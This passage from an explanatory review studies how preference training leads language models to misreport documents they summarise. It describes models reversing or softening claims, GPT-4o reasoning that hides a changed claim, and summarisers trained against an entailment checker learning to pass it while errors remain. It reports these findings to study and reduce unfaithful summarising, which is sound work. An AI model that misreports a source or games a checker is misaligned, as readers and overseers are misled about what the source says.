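The jump in the Tulu-3 gap is therefore evidence about training on another model's preferences. Human labellers who read the source might penalise a summary that reverses a claim more heavily, or they might, like the model, prefer the true statement. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have large gaps, but the study has no earlier versions of them to compare.

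GPT-4o's ratings could have caused the problem if it judged accuracy against real-world facts instead of the document. Its instructions reserved the lowest helpfulness score for answers with "significant inaccuracies or fabricated content", so it would have given a faithful summary of a false document a low score. Zahraei and colleagues similarly propose that faithful summaries of harmful claims are the rejected answers in the preference pairs, and that models learn to avoid summarising harmless claims faithfully too.

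### Training without safety data

To test the role of safety training, the researchers ran the Tulu 3 recipe themselves on Llama-3.1-8B, once with the full data and once without the safety examples. They used a model to find the examples in which an assistant refused, warned or moralised, then removed these and repeated some of the others to keep the amount of data the same.

| Training | Gap on safety | Gap on facts and mathematics | Overall gap |
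|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full data | 17.1 points | 10.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Supervised, no safety data | 14.9 points | 10.3 points | 8.7 points |
| DPO, full data | 40.4 points | 20.8 points | 21.8 points |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 points | 25.0 points | 20.2 points |

The filter lowered the DPO model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, so it removed a lot of safety training. But more than four fifths of the gap on safety documents remained, and the gap on facts and mathematics grew. These figures suggest that safety data contributes to unfaithfulness on safety documents, but most of the effect comes from something else in the preference data or from DPO itself. The researchers nevertheless call safety data a primary driver.

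DPO's effect also looks more moderate in this run than in the released 70-billion-parameter model. With the full data, the gap was 9.7 points after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added another 12.1. If the pretrained model had no gap, supervised fine-tuning produced almost half of the total.

### What the Tulu 3 reward model prefers

The researchers also used the Tulu 3 reward model to score faithful and unfaithful responses to the same documents. They wrote both kinds of response from fixed templates so that length and style would not affect the scores.

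| Claims | Faithful response scored higher | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 97.4% | 3.23 |
| Safety | 78.6% | 0.78 |
| Health misinformation (part of safety) | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| Facts and mathematics | 78.0% | 1.19 |
| False facts only, no mathematics | 23.1% | −1.06 |

The reward model usually scores faithful responses higher, so the preference data does not simply teach models to override documents. But the gap is smaller on safety, where a score difference of 0.78 implies a 69% probability that the faithful response is better, compared with 96% for a difference of 3.23. The reward model favours neither response on health misinformation, and it scores the unfaithful response higher on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth.

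A second comparison, using model-written summaries, gave a different result on safety. The unfaithful summaries scored slightly higher on average, though the difference could be chance. The researchers think that fluent, well-organised corrections earned points for their quality. Real training data also contains fluent answers, so the templates may make the reward model look more favourable to faithful summaries than it is in practice.

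Both comparisons are indirect evidence about the DPO stage, because DPO does not use a reward model. The researchers also did not train another algorithm on the same pairs, and they accept that the fault may lie in the preferences rather than in DPO. Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO and found similar average scores on general tests, but they did not test summaries of false documents.

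### Preference pairs that reward faithfulness

If the preferences cause the problem, better ones should reduce it. Zahraei and colleagues ran DPO on the supervised version of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred response was always a faithful summary of a conflicting document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same prompt.

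The supervised model that both versions started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under that prompt. It summarised 88.4% of the conflicting documents faithfully, compared with 86.7% after training on the new pairs. So the new pairs avoided much of the damage done by the original ones, but did not make the model more faithful to conflicting documents than it was before DPO. Some of the improvement may come from doing much less preference training, because the new set was less than 1% of the size of the original. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model had become less capable or less safe.

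### Asking for a faithful summary

Users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. The researchers told 15 models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. On conflicting documents, the share of faithful summaries rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 69.6% to 86.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 66.7% to 75.5%.

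Four models became less faithful under the new instruction, which ruled out disclaimers. Gemma-3 12B had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Without disclaimers, its faithful rate on social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Even GPT-4o still reversed some claims. One document asserted that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, but GPT-4o's summary said the researchers had found "no empirical evidence" for this.

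For most of the open models, it worked better to ask for the study's conclusion exactly as the document states it. The gap was 2.5 points for both Llama-3.1-70B and the DPO version of Tulu-3 70B, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 45.4 points, the largest measured.

Asking models to reason before summarising widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points but narrowed it for the DPO version of Tulu-3 70B from 31.2 to 26.1. GPT-4o's written reasoning often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would change the document's claim, so someone reading the reasoning would not have spotted the change.

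The researchers also changed Gemma-3 27B's internal activity while it was running, by removing a pattern that differed between the two documents in a pair. The model then responded faithfully to 28 of 30 hand-picked safety documents, up from 18. The sample is too small to establish this as a remedy, but the result supports the view that the model could already write faithful summaries.

### The judge and the templates

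To check the judge, five people assessed whether 100 summaries were faithful, and their majority verdict matched the judge's every time. However, the summaries all came from one model, and the people used the same rubric as the judge, so the check does not show whether the rubric is sensible.

One questionable rule in the rubric marks a summary as unfaithful if it uses a phrase such as "according to the document", which the rubric treats as weakening the claim. Many readers would consider such a phrase good practice because it shows who is making the claim. The 2020 summary of the airline article went wrong by leaving one out.

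The templates may also have looked suspicious for reasons other than the claim. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before summarising, only 42.4% of its summaries of *agreeing* documents were faithful, and only 10.3% of its summaries of conflicting ones. It often described the documents as fabricated, and said of one that "the document provides no specific data". That is a fair description of a template, and a real report with methods and results might not produce the same reaction.

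### Real posts about health

The researchers therefore tested seven models on 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The posts averaged 38 words, partly because the researchers cut longer ones at 300 characters. The table shows how often each model's summaries were unfaithful and in what way.

| Model | Unfaithful | Weakened the claim | Refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
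| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7% | 28.4% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 25.0% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 43.0% | 31.7% | 0.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.3% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.0% | 22.6% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 26.5% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 37.2% | 24.1% | 0.9% | 12.2% |

Reversed claims almost disappeared. There were two in the 4,592 summaries from this test and a repeat in which the models reasoned first. The researchers suggest that informal posts state their claims less forcefully, so models soften them instead of reversing them. Larger models were no less faithful here, and reasoning first lowered the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%.

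The evidence does not support the researchers' treatment of these rates as a minimum estimate of how often training makes models override a source. The posts have no matching versions with accepted claims, so nobody can tell how many of the failures are ordinary mistakes. The "weakened the claim" category also includes summaries that merely say "the post claims". If all of those were acceptable, Llama-3.1-70B's unfaithful rate would fall from 39.3% to 5.2%. The results on real posts confirm that models often distance themselves from dubious claims, but not that they often misreport them.

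### Reporting a claim and endorsing it

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish a request to summarise what a document claims from a request for guidance, such as "should I drink bleach?", where the model should intervene rather than repeat dangerous advice. In a summary, the model can report a false claim and then state separately that it is false.

A false statement may be the most important information in a document. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's account needs to know that the patient believes a vaccine changed their DNA, and someone screening articles for misinformation needs to know which ones make that claim.

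### Summaries that lose the source's tone

A summary can also include every fact and still misrepresent how strongly the writer feels. If a customer writes that a third missed delivery has left them "furious", the summary "the customer reports a delivery problem" leaves out their anger.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on Reddit posts and CNN/DM articles, keeping only texts with a clearly positive or negative tone. They used software to score the sentiment of each summary, then calculated the variance of the scores. A lower variance usually means that more summaries are close to neutral, but a set of equally angry summaries would also have a variance of zero.

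| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction under RLHF as 30–40%, but it ranges from 12% to 65% depending on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Three people also rated 50 pairs of summaries and found the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average expressiveness of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the supervised model's summaries.

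Strengthening the KL penalty reduced the variance further, which is puzzling because the penalty pulls the policy towards the supervised model and so should bring the variance back towards 0.210. Krasitskii and colleagues' explanation, that the penalty discourages rare, emotional words, is incomplete, because the penalty doesn't discourage a rare word that the policy and the supervised model are equally likely to use. But the pattern may be real, since Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty made summaries less varied.

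The researchers attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the KL penalty. Their table does not seem to support this, because the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 100%. The 82% therefore appears to be the negative share of the penalty's own effect. A companion paper from June 2026, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, compares the parts with each other and puts the penalty's share at 62%.

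Relaxing the penalty for emotional words raised the variance from 0.121 to between 0.158 and 0.167, which recovers 42% to 52% of what RLHF had removed. Both papers report the improvement as roughly 18% to 22% without explaining the calculation. ROUGE scores fell by at most half a point, but neither paper includes a human evaluation of whether the more expressive summaries were accurate.

The companion paper also compares summaries with their sources in eight languages. Sentiment variance fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in English and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian. The researchers produced the non-English texts by machine translation, which can itself alter tone. Shortening a text may also remove some of its emotion, and the multilingual comparison doesn't include a supervised model, which would help show how much of the loss came from RLHF.

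## Relying on a summary in place of the document: field studies and checks

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys a post to someone who cannot read the post. But in discussing risks, they described inaccurate news summaries as easy to notice, because "one simply has to read the original article". Most people use a summary to avoid reading the article, and checking the summary against it uses up the time saved.

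### Errors a reader can notice without the source

Readers can notice some errors from the generated text alone, either because it contradicts itself or because a claim conflicts with something they already know. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that in May 2025 Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

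An error that replaces one plausible statement with another is much harder to spot. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. According to one AI-written summary, a patient's dose of diabetes medication was increased because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, it was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test that might have shown a change had not yet been done. The summary's explanation was plausible, and the rater identified the error from the full record.

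Omissions are even harder to notice. A reader who does not know that a drug caused side effects cannot tell that the summary has left them out. People often ask for a summary because they don't know the subject, so they may be least able to spot the summary's errors when the document is most unfamiliar to them.

### How often people open the source

Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Google showed an AI-written summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

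The summaries may not fully explain that difference, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page. Neither problem is likely to account for a figure as low as 1%.

People report checking much more often than this. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reports that 42% of chatbot users in the institute's 2026 survey said they always or often click through to news sources. In a UK survey that Reeves (2026) describes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a smaller share, 26% of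 ChatGPT users, said they would click on at least one media link. A publishers' association commissioned that survey, and publishers lose income when readers don't click.

The surveys count people while Pew counted visits, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, the same person may check a political story but not a cooking time. People may also overstate how careful they are, and those who click on a link don't necessarily compare the article with the summary.

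Many readers see little need to check AI summaries. Separate BBC research cited in the EBU report found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as do almost half of those under 35.

### AI assistants answering questions about the news

In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. They told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria.

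| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Any of the five criteria | 45% |

The 45% includes failures other than errors in summarising, because an assistant answering a question also has to find articles, choose between them and combine them. Sourcing problems, which included missing links, were significant in 72% of Gemini's answers, although its accuracy was similar to that of the other assistants. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. When asked about bird flu, Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, which was misleading even if it was faithful to the article.

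Other answers misreported the article they cited, as an unfaithful summary does. In one ChatGPT answer, police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article, the new investigation began during his appeal. A Gemini answer described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The study's accuracy score also counts errors caused by outdated sources, so it doesn't measure how often answers misreported their sources.

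The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between that round and the later one, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the fall in accuracy problems is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. The rounds also differed in that the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first.

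The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for an audience, so their journalists may have been strict, but they also knew the stories well enough to notice subtle errors. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which describe assistants that are now about a year and a half old.

### Apple's news alerts and two court cases

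Apple's notification summaries are closer to ordinary summarising, because the software shortened a text it was given. In December 2024, it turned a BBC headline into a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps, and Apple suspended them for news in January 2025, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports.

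Willison (2024) mentions a second case, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". Headlines are already very short, so cutting them further can remove a word essential to the meaning. Willison understood that the model had about three billion parameters and ran on the phone itself, so its mistakes are weak evidence about much larger models.

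Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps later in 2025. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the new warning, which says that summarising may change a headline's meaning and ends with "Verify information." The summaries also carry a label. 9to5Mac reports that Apple disclosed little about what else had changed. Some errors are known to have reached readers, but their frequency can't be determined without a count of all the alerts.

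Two court cases from late 2026 show people relying on generated text without enough checking. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, describes one in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The statement took the place of the woman's own words, but the case is not a fair test of summarising because the officer asked for an emotional text.

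In the other case, a prosecutor cited a judgment that does not exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post by "guestposter", quotes the Guardian, which understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Trying to open the judgment would have revealed the mistake.

### Generated and human-written medical summaries

Hospitals can compare generated summaries with the ones their staff already write. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports an April 2025 test of a system built into the electronic records of a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a physician had written.

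| | Language model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Fully trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |

Total scores did not differ between the model's summaries and the physicians', and the difference in correctness was not statistically significant. But the reviewers did not fully trust 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians', and they rejected nine of the model's outright. A median gives little information about the worst cases, which matter most to a doctor who has only the summary.

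In the study of simulated primary care records, the AI-written summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Clinicians praised these summaries for not omitting important information, the opposite of the Dutch result for completeness. Raters also reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries but considered only one, the invented reason for the diabetes medication, a hallucination.

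### From sentence errors to summary errors

Someone who relies on a summary needs to know how likely the whole summary is to contain an error. If 3% of sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent of one another, a ten-sentence summary has about a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97^10).

Errors are often correlated. A model that misidentifies the speaker at the start of a transcript may get several sentences wrong, and a confusing document can cause more errors than a clear one. The next table keeps the average at 3% but changes how the errors are distributed.

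| Distribution of errors | Summaries with at least one error | Average number of errors in those summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 3% in every summary | 26% | 1.1 |
| 1% in most summaries, 21% in a tenth of them | 18% | 1.7 |
| None in most summaries, 30% in a tenth of them | 10% | 3.1 |

With an average of 0.3 errors per summary, between 3% and 30% of summaries contain an error. The share is 30% if every error is in a different summary, and 3% if every sentence is wrong in any summary that contains an error. If errors occur independently, the share is near the top of this range.

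In the EBU's figures, problems with sourcing, accuracy and context tended somewhat to occur in the same answers. If they had been independent, 53% of answers would have had at least one of them. Only 45% had a problem, even with two further criteria included. Part of this overlap may arise because a single false claim can count against both accuracy and sourcing.

Spot checks are more useful when errors cluster. A reader who compares three of a summary's ten sentences with the source has a 30% chance of finding the error if there is only one, and a 71% chance of finding at least one if there are three. Clustering also makes an average error rate less informative about any particular document. If the bad tenth of summaries are those of unfamiliar documents, someone who summarises only such documents faces a 30% error rate per sentence, and 97% of their ten-sentence summaries will contain an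 error.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and suggests that different types of error may occur in different parts of a summary. A reader who checks only the first few sentences could therefore miss some types.

### Checking each sentence against the source

Software can do some of this checking with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. A typical check works like this:

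1. A program splits the summary into sentences.
2. It pairs each sentence with the document, or with one passage at a time if the document is long.
3. The entailment model estimates the probability that the text supports the sentence. With several passages, the program can keep the highest estimate.
4. The program flags any sentence whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

A test that looks for support for each summary sentence in a single passage may reject a faithful sentence that combines facts from two distant passages, because neither passage supports it alone. Checks that generate questions from the summary and answer them from the document can identify which detail is wrong, but they take much longer to run. Neither method catches a summary that misleads only by leaving something out.

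Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) compared an entailment model's ratings with people's in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The 11-billion-parameter model checked the factual consistency of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSUM dataset. For a sample of 100 articles, three raters also checked each summary and were told to reject it for even a slight deviation from the article.

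| How the summarisation model learned | Checker accepted | Raters accepted as supported | Raters accepted as covering the main points | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, only on references the checker accepted | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

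The checker ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did, so it was useful for comparing them. But it passed far too many unfaithful summaries to be a reliable check on any particular one.

### Training with an entailment reward

The last two models in the table learned from the checker. Roit and colleagues started with the supervised model and used reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but replaced the reward model with the entailment model:

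reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

The first part rises with the checker's confidence that the article supports the summary. The second part is the KL penalty, with α set to 0.1 for the weaker version and 0.2 for the stronger one.

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that raters judged to be supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. Filtering the training references with the same checker raised the share by only four points. Entailment training needs no human comparisons or reference summaries, and it can use any document, unlike the rebuilt preference pairs for Tulu-3.

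Training against the checker also makes it less useful as a final test. The raters rejected 72.7% of the supervised model's summaries and the checker rejected 36.1%, so the checker must have accepted at least half of those the raters rejected. After training with the weaker penalty, the raters rejected 43.4% and the checker only 5.3%, so the checker must have accepted at least 88% of those the raters rejected. These bounds are approximate because the raters saw only a sample. The checker misses a larger share after training because training removes the errors it can detect and leaves the others.

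Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the model added a detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The checker accepted most of these additions. The researchers suspect that it relied on facts from its own training, so a checker, like the summarisation model, may fill gaps in the article with facts it learned in training.

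The main drawback of the entailment reward is that summaries lose detail. The researchers looked at 60 cases in which the checker's result changed during training, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. In one case, the model first wrote that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter", but later wrote only that they had been arrested. A much smaller model went further and cut its summaries to about half the length of the references.

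Raters thought that the larger model's summaries covered the main points better after training. A one-sentence news summary can omit a place or a criminal charge and still convey the main event, but omitting details from a contract summary could remove the exceptions. ROUGE fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but this is weak evidence of lost information, because raters accepted only 23.6% of the reference summaries as supported by the article.

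### The same check on Reddit posts and news

Roit and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's test of transfer from Reddit to CNN/DM. They trained their own models on the TL;DR dataset and ran the checker on the summaries OpenAI had released from its feedback-trained policy. The table shows the share of summaries the checker accepted.

| Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94.1% | 92.5% | 1.6 points |
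| Entailment reward | 99.4% | 95.0% | 4.4 points |
| OpenAI's human feedback policy | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 points |

These figures measure faithfulness separately from preference, unlike the win rates in most later versions of this test. By this measure, the feedback-trained policy became only slightly less faithful on news. The model with the entailment reward had the highest acceptance rate on both datasets but also the largest gap.

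The comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI's policy was a different, smaller model and wrote longer summaries, which gave it more chances to make an unsupported claim. On news, OpenAI's policy scored slightly higher than the supervised model in a second check based on questions and answers, at 70.4 against 69.5. No raters judged these summaries for faithfulness, and the checker was lenient on BBC articles, which suggests that all of its acceptance rates may be too high.

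### Checkers on new kinds of text

A checker can also be unfamiliar with a document. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) compared several automatic measures with people's ratings of faithfulness on four tasks. The measures included ROUGE, graphs of the relationships in a text, and scores from a language model. They then trained a small model to weight and combine these measures. The table shows how strongly each approach correlated with people's ratings.

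| Material | Best single measure | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to questions | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Answers to questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of conversations | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The best measure for one task could be poor at another. When the language model rated answers on a scale, its scores had a correlation of 0.815 for short answers but 0.232 for answers about a conversation. For summaries, how the model was used mattered more than whether it was combined with other measures. Scoring a whole summary at once gave a correlation of only 0.164, while the best method, which scored each point separately and averaged the results, reached 0.578. That method compared the points with a human-written summary, which someone who needs a summary would not have.

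Combining the measures raised the correlation with human judgements of summaries by 0.003. With about 100 judgements, the standard error of such a correlation is roughly 0.07, so this is no evidence of an improvement. Malin and colleagues also set the weights separately for each task. Their results show that checkers do better on some tasks than on others, but not how well a checker works when a developer sets its weights on one kind of document and uses it on another.

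In Williams's 2026 study of clinical trial summaries, an entailment program's scores had almost no correlation with a person's scores for unsupported claims.

A summary without warnings is less reassuring when the checker is weaker. Suppose again that 3% of sentences are unfaithful, and that a checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of faithful ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it flags 24 of the 30 unfaithful ones and about 49 faithful ones, so only a third of its warnings are right. A ten-sentence summary without warnings still has a 6% chance of containing an error. If the checker catches only 40% of errors on an unfamiliar kind of document, that chance rises to 18%, but the user still sees no warnings.

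### Quoting instead of paraphrasing

Copying sentences from the source avoids paraphrasing errors, and it made the 2019 model's news summaries almost always accurate. It also makes checking easier, because the reader can search the document for the exact words.

This works only if the words are copied exactly. A language model generates a quotation as it does any other text, and can change the wording. In the EBU study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. The figure was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. In one answer, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article quoted her as saying "savage pay cuts".

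A simple program can catch altered or invented quotations by searching the source for each quotation and flagging any without an exact match. Unlike an entailment model, it only compares wording, so an unfamiliar subject should not make it less accurate. But it will accept a real quotation attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal, although the article it cited named the minister. The program would also accept the line from a satirical radio programme that Gemini used to answer a serious question about Elon Musk.

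### Declining to summarise unfamiliar documents

A system can also decline to summarise a document that looks too unfamiliar, as Ren and colleagues proposed in 2022. For example, it can compare the model's internal representation of the document with those of the training documents, and abstain or pass the document to a person if the distance is above a threshold.

A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar posts but also more familiar ones. LeVine and colleagues' method, which used a reward model's scores, ranked a translated Reddit post as less familiar than an English one 63% of the time. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 20% of the English posts would reject only about 36% of the translated ones, so the system would still summarise nearly two thirds of the posts it was supposed to avoid.

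Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect predictor of errors. In the study of unpublished short stories, a story's predictability to a language model did not correlate with the faithfulness of its summaries. A familiarity score might miss the documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which had an ordinary subject and layout but made a claim that models reject.

Commercial assistants rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The EBU report also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. A fluent answer is therefore not evidence that the document is within the system's abilities.

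### When to open the source

Whether to rely on a summary depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a summary has a 26% chance of containing an error, one in ten summaries with an error would lead the reader to a wrong decision, and checking the document takes ten minutes. The chance of a wrong decision is then 2.6%. If a wrong decision would waste an hour, the expected loss is under two minutes, so checking isn't worth the time. Checking becomes worthwhile when a wrong decision would waste more than about six and a half hours. A wrong decision about a drug dose or a court filing would do far more harm than that. The chance of error is uncertain for an unfamiliar kind of document, so it makes sense to assume a higher one.

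A summary is usually good enough for choosing what to read next. If it makes an irrelevant document sound relevant, the reader finds out on opening it. Leaving out the relevant part is a more serious mistake, because the reader then never opens the document. Someone who wants a few useful articles can accept that risk, but a lawyer who has to find every document about a particular payment should search the full texts as well.

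Readers need the source when they intend to act on a specific claim, quote it or pass it on as fact. Numbers, names, causes and who said what are worth checking first, because errors in them can look plausible. Searching the document for the relevant passage is often enough to confirm a claim, but not to find what the summary left out. To find omissions, readers have to check where the document is likely to state its limits, such as the exceptions in a contract or the side effects in a trial report.
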